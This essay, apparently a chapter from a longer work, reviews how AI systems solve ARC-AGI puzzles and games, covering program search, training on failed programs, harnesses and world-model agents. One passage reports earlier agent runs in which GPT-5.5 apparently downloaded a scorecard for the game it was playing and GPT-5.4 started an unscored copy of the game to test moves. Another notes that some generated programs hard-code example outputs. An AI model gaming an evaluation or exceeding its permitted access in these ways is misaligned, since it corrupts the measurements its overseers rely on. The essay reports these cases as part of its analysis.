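The program goes through the columns, collects the colored squares in order and puts the black squares above them. The bottom row of its answer to the test is 5 2 8.

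A shorter function also fits both examples. It replaces the two lines inside the loop with `columns.append(sorted(column))`, which puts the numbers in each column in ascending order. In the examples, the numbers happen to be in that order already, so falling and sorting give the same grids. In the test, the results differ because sorting moves the 7 below the 2 and makes the bottom row 5 7 8. The examples don't show which rule is right, but people prefer the falling rule because they know that things fall.

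People do well on the real puzzles. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the designers kept only those that at least two people had solved.

### Why Chollet measures efficiency

The puzzles grew out of Chollet's (2019) definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it has had and how far the new tasks differ from that experience. If one person needs five rounds to play a card game well and another needs 5,000 to reach the same level, the first learned more efficiently. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, explains that developers can make a system skilled by giving it unlimited prior knowledge or training data, which hides how well the system generalizes.

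Recall is the extreme case, since a model that remembers the answer has already seen that puzzle. Large-scale search is also poor evidence, because brute force with no intelligence could solve any task given unlimited resources, as Case and Danger note in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, citing Chollet. Chollet's definition of intelligence includes knowledge and experience but not computing time, so ARC Prize also tracks what each system costs to run. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a contest limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

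Some critics think the definition is too closely tied to one kind of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, warns that the benchmark may measure aptitude for abstraction puzzles rather than general intelligence. That would matter more for claims about general intelligence than for the question of how a model solved a particular puzzle.

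### Eight thousand programs per puzzle

In 2024, a researcher showed how far a language model could get by making many guesses. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write around 8,000 programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o receives the puzzle as images and text, reasons about the rule and writes a Python function for it. The software repeats this about 5,000 times.
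2. The computer runs every function on the example inputs and compares the results with the example outputs.
3. If few functions fit, the software picks the 12 that came closest. It shows GPT-4o what each one produced and what it should have produced, and asks for a corrected version, about 3,000 times in all.
4. The functions that reproduce every example run on the test input and vote on the answer. The three most common grids become the submissions.

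In the small puzzle above, the falling and sorting functions would both reach the fourth step, and the vote would decide between them.

This method solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles. On 100 easier training puzzles it solved 72%, compared with 85% for people recruited online. Before any programs were revised, accuracy rose by about three percentage points each time the number of programs doubled. At that rate, gaining ten more points would require about ten times as many programs.

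Some probability helps to explain why the gains slow down like this. If a model writes a correct program with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one correct program in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try has a probability p = 1/2,000 of solving a puzzle, at least one of eight tries succeeds 0.4% of the time, and at least one of 8,000 succeeds 98% of the time. Puzzles differ in difficulty, so p may be 1/10 for one and 1/100,000 for another. If the values of p are spread fairly evenly across these orders of magnitude, each doubling of the number of tries, k, solves about the same number of additional puzzles.

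The method relied on Greenblatt's work as well as on many tries. He spent about six days on it, including time on the prompts and on text versions of the grids that GPT-4o could read more easily. He estimates that without revisions, his best prompt would have needed 100,000 programs per puzzle to reach 50%, and his first prompt 1.5 million. Some of the tries made up for errors rather than a lack of ideas, because GPT-4o often misread larger grids and wrote programs that were off by one row or column.

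Greenblatt argues that the result contradicts Chollet's view that language models do not work out new programs on the fly. He reasons that six thousand random Python programs would solve nothing, so GPT-4o must have learned something about each puzzle from its examples. In a reply quoted in the comments under Greenblatt's post, Chollet calls the method "discrete program search". He says the number of possible programs grows explosively with their length, and a neural network helps by directing the search to the right area. In both accounts, the model makes good guesses and the computer discards the bad ones, so the dispute is mainly about whether good guessing counts as learning.

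Greenblatt chose the strategy of having GPT-4o write programs, test them and revise the ones that failed. GPT-4o had to find the rule for each puzzle. In the Brainfuck experiment, by contrast, the agents wrote generators without being told to.

### Learning from failed programs

Generating more programs with the same model helps only up to a point. In *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) therefore trained models on the models' own attempts. Their system, SOAR, samples 3,000 programs for a puzzle, makes 3,000 revisions and then trains the model on a selection of the results.

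Most of the programs are wrong, but each one correctly solves some other puzzle. The sorting function fails on a puzzle about falling squares, but if SOAR replaces the original output grids with the ones the function produced, the result is a correctly solved puzzle about sorting. This gives the model many more examples to learn from than the few correct programs alone would.

The table shows the percentage of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles that each model solved.

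| Model | One program | 6,000 programs | 3,000 programs, 3,000 revisions | The same after SOAR training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 14B | 1.0 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 1.5 | 12.9 | 25.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.8 | 18.5 | 25.6 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5 | 19.8 | 26.3 | 45.5 |

Without training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts. With training, it scored more than twice as high with the same number of attempts. Better guesses can also greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 20.8% of the puzzles with a single program each, more than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model solved with 6,000 attempts before training.

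Pooling the programs from all five trained models raised the score to 52%. For 57.3% of the puzzles, at least one program in the pool gave the right answer, so voting discarded a right answer on about one puzzle in twenty.

SOAR's method did badly on ARC-AGI-2. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, two contestants report scoring 1.67% after three months of work. Even sampling programs from the strongest models they used produced fully correct ones for only 8 of the 120 public evaluation puzzles. They also found that roughly 5–20% of the programs contained hard-coded output grids. The crudest kind checks whether the input is the one from example 1 and, if so, returns the output from example 1. Such a program gets every example right but has no rule to apply to a new grid.

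### Writing a rule or predicting the grid

A model can also skip the program and write the output grid directly, as a person would. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy to write a Python function and another to predict the output grid. Both copies learned from the same 100,000 artificial puzzles, which GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini had created by remixing 100 human-written programs.

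On the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, the program writer solved 18.8% with 2,048 tries per puzzle, and the grid predictor solved 15.3%. A combined system, which used the predicted grid only if no program fitted the examples, solved 26.5%, because the two copies solved partly different puzzles.

The programs did better on puzzles that need precise calculation or combine several concepts, while direct prediction did better on those that depend on a looser visual impression. Models of the same kind solved much the same puzzles even when trained from different random starting points, so the difference wasn't due to chance. With more training data and extra training on each puzzle's own examples, the combined system scored 54.4%, close to the human average of 60.2%.

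Other methods can therefore solve novel puzzles too, and sometimes they work better than writing a program. The advantage of a program is that the computer can check a rule against the examples before using it. But about 9% of the programs that fitted all the examples still gave the wrong answer on the test, as the sorting function does.

### A search with no neural network

Removing the language model can show what it contributes. Case and Danger built AlexNot, a program search with no neural network. It keeps a population of short programs, changes them and favors the ones that compress the examples best. A program compresses the examples well if it and a list of its mistakes take up less space than the grids themselves. Hand-written pattern-matchers, based on the same basic concepts as the puzzles, guide which changes to try.

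AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles (13.33%), and each puzzle took about 30 seconds of processor time and cost $0.000035. Case and Danger say that the designers of ARC-AGI-2 removed every puzzle that brute force could solve, so a better-guided search evidently solves some of the rest.

They call the score on par with the top three systems in the 2025 contest, the third of which scored 12.64%. The comparison favors AlexNot because it was tested on public puzzles, which developers can look at, while the contest used private ones. According to a comment under Greenblatt's post, one system scored 54% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and only 37% on the private ones.

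If AlexNot solves a puzzle, a correct answer from a language model is weak evidence of anything beyond search. A correct answer is stronger evidence when AlexNot fails the puzzle, though another search program with more time or better pattern-matchers might solve it. Comparing results puzzle by puzzle is therefore more useful than subtracting 13.33% from a model's score.

AlexNot also relies on what Chollet calls prior knowledge, because its developers chose which patterns it should look for. The baseline therefore estimates how well search, a known technique, does with concepts supplied by people, rather than how well chance alone would do.

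Search and neural networks also seem to solve different puzzles. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, which had won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03%, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. However, the two scores may come from different sets of hidden puzzles.

### From 24% to 91% in a year

In late 2025, better results on ARC-AGI-2 came from adding more rounds of testing and revision to stronger models. Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each built such a system around Grok 4, a reasoning model from xAI. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) gives scores of 29.4% for Berman's system and 26.0% for Pang's. Pang's system wrote Python programs and built up a library of useful routines. Berman's wrote its rules in English, so a model had to carry them out instead of an interpreter.

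A company called Poetiq ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a similar loop. Chollet and colleagues report that this raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. The model was the same in both cases, so the extra 23 points came from the loop and about 38 times as much spending.

Entries in the ARC Prize contest, which run offline with limited computing power, were much further behind at the time but had caught up a year later. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in results announced on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%. Commercial models had reached similar scores by then. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

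Chen's score is better evidence against recall than the commercial models' scores. Commercial models take the test on "semi-private" puzzles, which have passed through the companies' servers and could have leaked. The private puzzles have stayed off those servers, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's result came from the hidden part of the test. Neither news report explains how Chen's system works, so the score alone doesn't show whether it wrote programs, but researchers can check because the winning systems are open source.

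The method behind another high-scoring system is clearer. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes coding agents built on an open Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several agents independently write and test programs for the same puzzle, each in its own workspace. A "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard and 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games.

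The ARC-AGI-2 run took up to twelve hours on four modest graphics processors, or about three minutes for each of the contest's 240 hidden puzzles. That is close to the 2.3 minutes people typically spend on a puzzle, and it almost certainly leaves no time to generate thousands of programs for each one. The two contestants who had tried SOAR's method couldn't generate that many on the same kind of hardware even with a model of 4 billion parameters, and Frieder's model has 176 billion before compression. These agents must have relied on making better guesses and learning more from each failure.

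In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that matching people's accuracy on these puzzles was mainly a matter of engineering, but that matching their efficiency would take new ideas. Frieder credits his system's performance to many complementary choices in design and training, none of them decisive alone. That suggests engineering also closed much of the gap in running costs, at least for this system.

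Chollet's definition takes account of experience, however, not running costs. The contest limits how much computing a system does during the test, but not how much training its starting language model has had, and that training counts as experience. Systems trained from scratch are a better test of his idea. According to Faisal, one such model, with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. CompressARC, an earlier system that Chollet and colleagues describe, trains a new network for each puzzle, using only that puzzle's grids. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

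### Proposals, selection and tries

When a model proposes many programs and a test selects one, the idea behind the solution could come from the model, the test or the number of attempts. The test contributes little. Choosing one program out of 8,000 supplies about 13 bits of information (log₂ 8,000), while matching a single 3×3 output with random colors would take about a billion tries, equivalent to 30 bits. The rest of the rule must already be in the proposals or come from feedback on the model's failed outputs.

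The number of tries affects how much credit the model deserves for its proposals. Suppose one model finds the right rule on half its tries and another finds it once in 2,000. With 8,000 tries each and a perfect test, both will nearly always solve the puzzle. The first model has understood the examples, while the second has produced a correct program among thousands of wrong ones, and nobody could tell which it was without the test. The second model relies mostly on the test to identify which combinations of ideas are worth keeping.

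An evaluator can tell these cases apart by reporting both the final score and how often a single program is correct, as Pourcel and colleagues did. The same question arises for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which use a similar loop to look for new results in mathematics.

### New rules from familiar parts

Keeping the test puzzles private prevents a model from recalling their answers, but the model can still know the benchmark well. Chollet and colleagues found a sign of this when they tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. Their software presented the grids as lists of numbers and never mentioned ARC or any colors, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and identified 6 as magenta. Those are the colors ARC uses for these numbers.

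Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. They suspect that models can now "overfit" even a private test if its puzzles are too similar to the public ones, but they can't say how much this raises scores. The color names show that the model recognized the format, but not that it had seen the particular puzzle or its answer.

Other evidence suggests that the concepts in the puzzles are familiar too. Vakde observes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. Li and colleagues found that writing more example programs by hand soon stopped helping, and they suggest that the first hundred or so had already covered nearly all the important concepts.

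A correct answer to a private puzzle is therefore good evidence that the system found a rule it had not met in that form before. In Boden's terms, this is a small act of exploration or combination, and it may well be new to the model. The answer is much weaker evidence of a new technique, because the rule consists of familiar concepts and the people who built the harness supplied the method of guessing and testing. The foundation seems to see the same limit, since Faisal reports that its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will focus on tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones.

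## Simulating the unexplained games of ARC-AGI-3

The earlier ARC-AGI puzzles come with solved examples that show the rule. In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, players have to produce their own examples by trying actions. Each task is a turn-based game on a 64×64 grid with 16 colors. Players see the grid and a list of permitted actions, but nobody tells them what the shapes are, what the actions do or how to win.

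The 25 public games have 183 levels, and later levels usually build on the rules of earlier ones. The official score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, compares the number of actions a player takes on each level with a baseline set by people who were new to the game. A player scores 100% by finishing every level in no more actions than the baseline, and loses points for extra actions and unfinished levels. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48%.

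Counting actions fits Chollet's view that intelligence is efficient learning, and it also penalizes blind trial and error. With four possible actions, there are about a trillion different sequences of 20 actions. Some games also have an action that requires the player to pick one of 4,096 cells. A high score is therefore good evidence that the agent didn't search exhaustively in the game itself, but it could still have searched outside the game, because it can think and compute between actions without losing points.

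### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

Companies' models play semi-private games, as they do in ARC-AGI-2. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, puts the best verified score on these games at 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for September, one for each harness. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

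| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In September, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores came from different harnesses and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. The like-for-like improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months.

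### What each harness keeps

The harness determines how much a model remembers about the game so far. In the standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between actions, in a form that outsiders can't read. It also uses compaction, which replaces the older parts of the conversation with a summary when the conversation gets too long.

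OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness understated what its models could do. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves with brief notes. Sol therefore had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. That is room for at most about 42 grids of 4,096 cells each, while some levels take people hundreds of actions.

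When OpenAI's researchers turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol also solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level.

OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells the interface it recommends, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra on hidden games support the argument. The table shows Astra's score and the total cost of each run at four levels of reasoning effort.

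| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer actions. It also raised the score considerably with the standard harness, but it barely changed the score with the adapter. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. The effect on the score probably differed because with the adapter Astra could work out a rule once and keep using it, whereas with the standard harness it had to reconstruct whatever was missing from its notes.

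The adapter is probably the better test of Astra's creativity, because it adds memory but no ideas about how to play. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, even if they were good at discovering rules. ARC Prize still has a reasonable case for keeping a plain harness. According to OpenAI, the foundation reasoned that a simple harness makes a model's weaknesses more visible and comparisons between companies fairer.

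OpenAI says the official harness has no tools, and nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter suggests that it lets the model run code. Astra therefore seems to have reached 99.9% by simulating the games in its own reasoning. Other teams reached similar scores on the public games by having models write programs that simulated the games.

### Writing the rules as a program

Such a program is an executable world model, like the Befunge-98 simulator that Opus wrote, but the agent has to write it without seeing the rules.

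A tiny invented game shows how this works. It has a 5×5 grid, with digits for the colored cells and dots for the empty ones, and four actions numbered 1 to 4. The agent tries action 4 and then action 1:

```
Start          After action 4    After action 1
. . . . 1      . . . . 1         . 2 . . 1
. . . . .      . . . . .         . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .         . . . . .
. . . . .      . . . . .         . . . . .
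2 . 1 3 .      . 2 1 3 .         . . 1 3 .
```

After the first action, the agent guesses that the 2 is its piece, that the 1s are walls, and that the four actions move the piece one cell up, down, left and right. It writes this guess as code:

```
MOVES = {1: (-1, 0), 2: (1, 0), 3: (0, -1), 4: (0, 1)}

def step(grid, row, col, action):
    down, right = MOVES[action]
    if is_free(grid, row + down, col + right):
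        row, col = row + down, col + right
    return row, col
```

The function `is_free` checks that a cell is inside the grid and is not a wall.

The agent then tries action 1 and replays both recorded actions in the program. The program predicts the first move correctly but not the second, where it moves the piece up one cell and the real piece went all the way to the top. The agent now guesses that the piece slides until something blocks it, and that it moved only one cell the first time because a wall was in the way. The agent changes `if` to `while` in the code, and the program then reproduces both moves.

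Next, the agent plans. It guesses that the aim is to reach the 3, and has the computer try each action on its own in the program, then every pair of actions. There are only 20 of these sequences, and trying them uses no actions in the real game. Action 4 followed by action 2 moves the piece right along the top row until the wall in the corner stops it, then down to the 3.

Finally, the agent carries out the plan and compares each new grid with the program's prediction. As with the falling and sorting functions, more than one rule can fit the evidence. Both recorded moves also fit a rule under which the piece slides when it moves up but goes only one cell when it moves right. The first planned action would leave the piece in the third column under that rule, but in the fourth under the sliding rule. If a grid differed from the prediction, the agent would stop and revise the program. Here the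 grids match, the piece lands on the 3, and the level ends after four actions, one more than a player who already knew the rules would have needed.

The computer did the search in this example, but the search was trivial once the agent had the right rule. The useful idea was that one sliding rule could explain two moves that looked different. In larger games, planning may take a long search, but a program that searches with the wrong rules will return bad plans as if they were correct.

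### Agents that work like physicists

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that follows these steps in the real games. It runs in OpenAI's Codex and starts with nearly empty templates for four pieces of code. An engine applies the rules, as the `step` function above does. Another piece reads the starting position from the first grid, a renderer draws the predicted grid, and a planner looks for winning sequences. Rodionov also supplied a verifier, which replays earlier attempts and compares the grids, and a plan executor, which stops at the first wrong prediction.

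The agent repeatedly receives prompts to simplify its program, for example by replacing special cases with a shared rule. Like AlexNot's search, this favors rules that compress the observations. In the tiny game, a single sliding rule is shorter than separate rules for up and right, and more likely to hold on the next level.

The agent scored 58.12% on the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and finished 15 of them. It scored 41.29% with GPT-5.4 and finished 8. Rodionov developed it mostly on one of these games but put no game-specific code or hints in it.

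Some earlier versions of the agent had found shortcuts. In one run, GPT-5.5 seems to have identified the public game it was playing and downloaded a scorecard or similar material from the web. In an older run, GPT-5.4 apparently started a second copy of the game to try out moves without being scored. A second copy is a perfect world model, so an agent could use it to search without limit and without understanding the rules. Rodionov discarded the results from those versions, hid the names of the games and cut off general internet access.

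Zeng and colleagues say that their harness, Schema, has models "play like physicists". They divide the work into two problems. State grounding means deciding which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties matter. Mechanism discovery means finding out how actions change those properties. In the tiny game, recognizing the 2 as a piece is state grounding, and changing `if` to `while` is mechanism discovery. State grounding is easy to overlook. In *OPINE-World*, Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026) say that earlier systems learned programs of this kind quickly when people had supplied the symbols in advance, but that this approach isn't enough when the symbols and the goal are unknown and keep changing.

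Schema scored about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores are somewhat generous because when a game scored below 80, the researchers reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, Sol had scored only 13.33% on the same games with the official harness, and rerunning some of them can't explain a difference that large.

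### Is the program necessary?

Schema and Rodionov's first agent each combined several ideas, so their scores don't show which ones helped. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, therefore compared four variants of a simpler agent:

1. The text-only variant had to keep a written description of the game's rules.
2. The program variant also had to maintain a program of the rules, with code for planning, in any form it liked.
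3. The simplification variant also received prompts to simplify the program.
4. The verification variant also had to reproduce every recorded grid exactly, and received templates and programs for checking this.

All four variants could run Python, so even the text-only one could write and discard small scripts. The experiment therefore tested whether agents benefit from having to maintain a simulator, rather than from access to code in general.

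Each variant played the 25 public games once with GPT-5.4 and once with GPT-5.5, at two reasoning effort settings. The table gives the average scores and, in parentheses, how many of the 183 levels were unfinished.

| Model and effort | Text only | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% (85) | 33.5% (92) | 30.6% (88) | 39.2% (78) |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% (71) | 44.7% (73) | 53.1% (59) | 53.7% (45) |
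| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% (36) | 51.2% (53) | 58.4% (34) | 65.6% (22) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% (17) | 69.7% (17) | 73.1% (14) | 74.8% (12) |

The scores for individual games fit a rule in which the second level counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on. Because later levels count more, an agent that plays the first four of six levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores only 10/21, or 47.6%, a number that appears repeatedly in Rodionov's results.

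Model and effort level mattered most. The average score across the four variants rose from 34.4% in the weakest setting to 72.5% in the strongest. Requiring a program helped in only one of the four settings, and with GPT-5.5 the text-only variant did better at both effort levels. Rodionov suggests that maintaining the simulator distracted the agent from solving the game.

That explanation may be unnecessary. Each variant played each game only once per setting, and luck strongly affected the scores. In one game, the verification variant scored 100% with GPT-5.4 but 4.76% with the stronger GPT-5.5, both at extra-high effort. The largest loss from requiring a program was 7.7 points. Judging by the scores for individual games, its standard error is about 5 points, so the loss could easily be due to chance. The results still rule out the large benefit Rodionov had expected.

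The evidence for verification is stronger, because the variant that used it came first in every setting. If the four variants were equally good and the settings independent, this would happen about once in 256 times. But verification wasn't the only way this variant differed from the others. It had ready-made code to build on, like the agents that received a helper library for Brainfuck, and this may have helped as much as the checking. It also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text-only variant.

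Rodionov then ran updated versions of the text-only and verification variants with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Effort and variant | Score | Levels finished (of 183) | Actions | Weighted tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra high, text only | 92.3% | 178 | | 32.3 |
| Extra high, verification | 99.0% | 183 | 8,347 | 90.8 |
| Maximum, text only | 96.0% | 183 | 10,111 | 30.6 |
| Maximum, verification | 98.8% | 183 | 7,758 | 103.5 |

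At maximum effort, the text-only variant finished all 183 levels in 41% fewer actions than the human baseline of 17,135, without having to maintain a simulator. Rodionov concludes that the answer to the question in the paper's title is no for this model at this setting on these games.

Rodionov also cautions that Sol's training data may have included descriptions or solutions of the games, because OpenAI released the model after the games became public. GPT-5.5 came out after the games too. The harness left out ARC's name and the names of the games, which makes recall less likely, but a model could still recognize a game by its appearance.

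The text-only variant was also less independent than its name suggests. Its prompt told the agent to build a world model, plan with it, and remember that simulation inside it is free. The prompt left out only the requirement to write the world model as a lasting program. After each lost attempt, another prompt told the agent to analyze the failure and update its description of the rules.

On the same 25 games at maximum effort, Sol scored about 13% with the official harness, 38% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning, and 96% in Rodionov's text-only variant. The 58-point gain between the last two scores must have come partly from Python, partly from being able to save files and partly from the advice in the prompts, but nobody seems to have measured these separately. A variant without Python would show how much the agent relied on delegation, and a variant that could run code but got no advice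 would show whether Sol would build a world model on its own.

### Who supplied the strategy

In Schema and in Rodionov's agents, people told the models to guess the rules, write them down, test the guesses and plan by simulation. This is a basic version of the scientific method, which is very well documented. The models had to work out the rules of each game themselves. Rodionov used the same prompt for every game, so nobody could have put a particular game's rules in it. A model that follows instructions to experiment can still deserve credit for what it discovers, as a student does in a laboratory course, but not for the idea of experimenting.

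Harness developers tend to emphasize the harness. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from 30% to 100% with an agent system called AVO, and describes this as evidence that such performance can come from system design, not model capability alone. Strands Agents, another harness, raised the same model's score from 30.16% on the official test to 99.95%, and the agent wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. Since two separately built harnesses produced almost the same improvement, neither one's particular design was essential. Most of the improvement may come from giving a strong model memory, tools and room to experiment.

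Results from ARC Prize's own contest support the same conclusion. According to ARC Prize, three systems won the first milestone prize in 2026, and the agent wrote code in only one of them. In the other two, the model chose each action directly. Tufa Labs, whose agent wrote code, reported that hand-crafted tools hurt its performance. The agents that Frieder describes test their guesses with short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, so they too follow the experimental method without having to maintain a full simulator.

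GPT-6 Astra is a more interesting case because, as far as ARC Prize's description shows, nobody told it how to represent the games. ARC Prize says that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, writing their mechanics as logical rules and developing its own shorthand to track the position and plan its actions. ARC Prize considers this a key behavior and called these world models the most precise it had seen for new environments. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

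Astra's notes for a game called s5i5, for example, include "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". According to ARC Prize, this records the level, the direction a hub points and the lengths of the mechanisms. Other notes link each operation to the exact controls that perform it. The shorthand does the same job as the variables in a program, but Astra has to apply the rules itself because no interpreter runs the notes.

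Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and manipulates explicit symbolic world models, an approach he has advocated for nearly a decade. But he says the key question is how robust this ability is, and that success on ARC-AGI does not prove a system has general intelligence. He expects many problems in open-ended real-world tasks. He also complains that the public knows little about how Astra works.

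Marcus's claim of vindication is partly right. The notes support his view that explicit symbols help with problems like these, but they give weaker support to his view that neural networks need a separate symbolic system. In the Tower of Hanoi dispute, Python did the symbolic work for the neural network, so he could credit the combination of the two. Here, the network apparently wrote the symbols and worked out what followed from them. Unless OpenAI has built some other component into Astra, this looks more like a network learning to handle symbols than like a hybrid.

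Inventing a shorthand is also less original than it sounds, because chess players and chemists use compact notations and models have read many of them. The harness partly led to the note-taking, since the standard version carries forward only what the model writes down, and short notes are useful when memory is limited. OpenAI's training may also have encouraged such notes, but outsiders can't check. Astra probably deserves more credit for deciding what to record. To write "hub q2", it had to understand part of that particular game's structure by noticing that a shape on the screen was a hub, that the hub could turn, and that its direction mattered.

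s5i5 is one of the 25 public games and had been available for months before Astra came out, so the example can't show that Astra discovered those facts while playing. Notes from a hidden game would be much better evidence.

### What hidden games add

The designers of ARC-AGI-3 describe the public games as an easier demonstration set and warn against treating developers' self-reported scores as progress toward general intelligence. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The results for Schema, AVO, Strands and Rodionov's agents are all for public games, so they show that the methods work, but not how well the methods would do on games that neither the model nor the developer could have seen.

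Hidden games mainly help rule out recall. Astra's 99.9% on the semi-private set is therefore stronger evidence of discovery than Sol's 96% on the public one, though the scores are close. The fully private games are even more secure, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. Frontier models had scored below 1% on the semi-private games nine months earlier, so memorized solutions are a poor explanation for this progress.

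As with the static puzzles, hiding the games doesn't rule out practice on similar ones. A developer could make thousands of small grid games with sliding pieces, switches and doors, and train a model on them. According to a comment on Hacker News, Chollet predicted that a leading model would saturate the benchmark in about a year, depending on "how much it gets explicitly targeted". It took about half that time. Companies rarely reveal enough about their training for outsiders to tell whether they targeted the benchmark.

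A high score would still mean something after practice of this kind, since people also bring years of experience with games. But the model would then be picking the right rule from a familiar collection, which takes less originality than thinking of a kind of rule it has never met, even though both could take the same number of actions.

Records of play can help distinguish them. Rodionov cites an ARC Prize analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some agents noticed what an action did in one place but never combined such observations into a correct general rule. Others finished an early level without learning anything that helped on the next. Some mistook the new game for a familiar one and carried over ideas that didn't fit. An evaluator could test for this with hidden games that look like well-known ones but follow different rules. The evaluator could then measure how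 soon an agent's notes or program change after the first observation that contradicts the familiar rules.

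## Altered riddles, forbidden techniques and traces of training data

Researchers at Princeton have already tested models on lookalikes of this kind, using riddles instead of games.

### Riddles without a trick

For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick disappeared. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. In another riddle, the question is which is the largest: circle, square or triangle. The answer is the triangle, because the word has the most letters. In the altered version, the choices are a tiny triangle, a medium circle and a large rectangle.

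Nine models answered each of the 60 questions ten times, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. None used an extended reasoning mode. The researchers also had 100 adults answer six questions each on paper, with no time limit.

To find out which riddles the models had memorized, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and asked it to continue the text word for word. The last column of the table shows how many riddles each model recited almost exactly.

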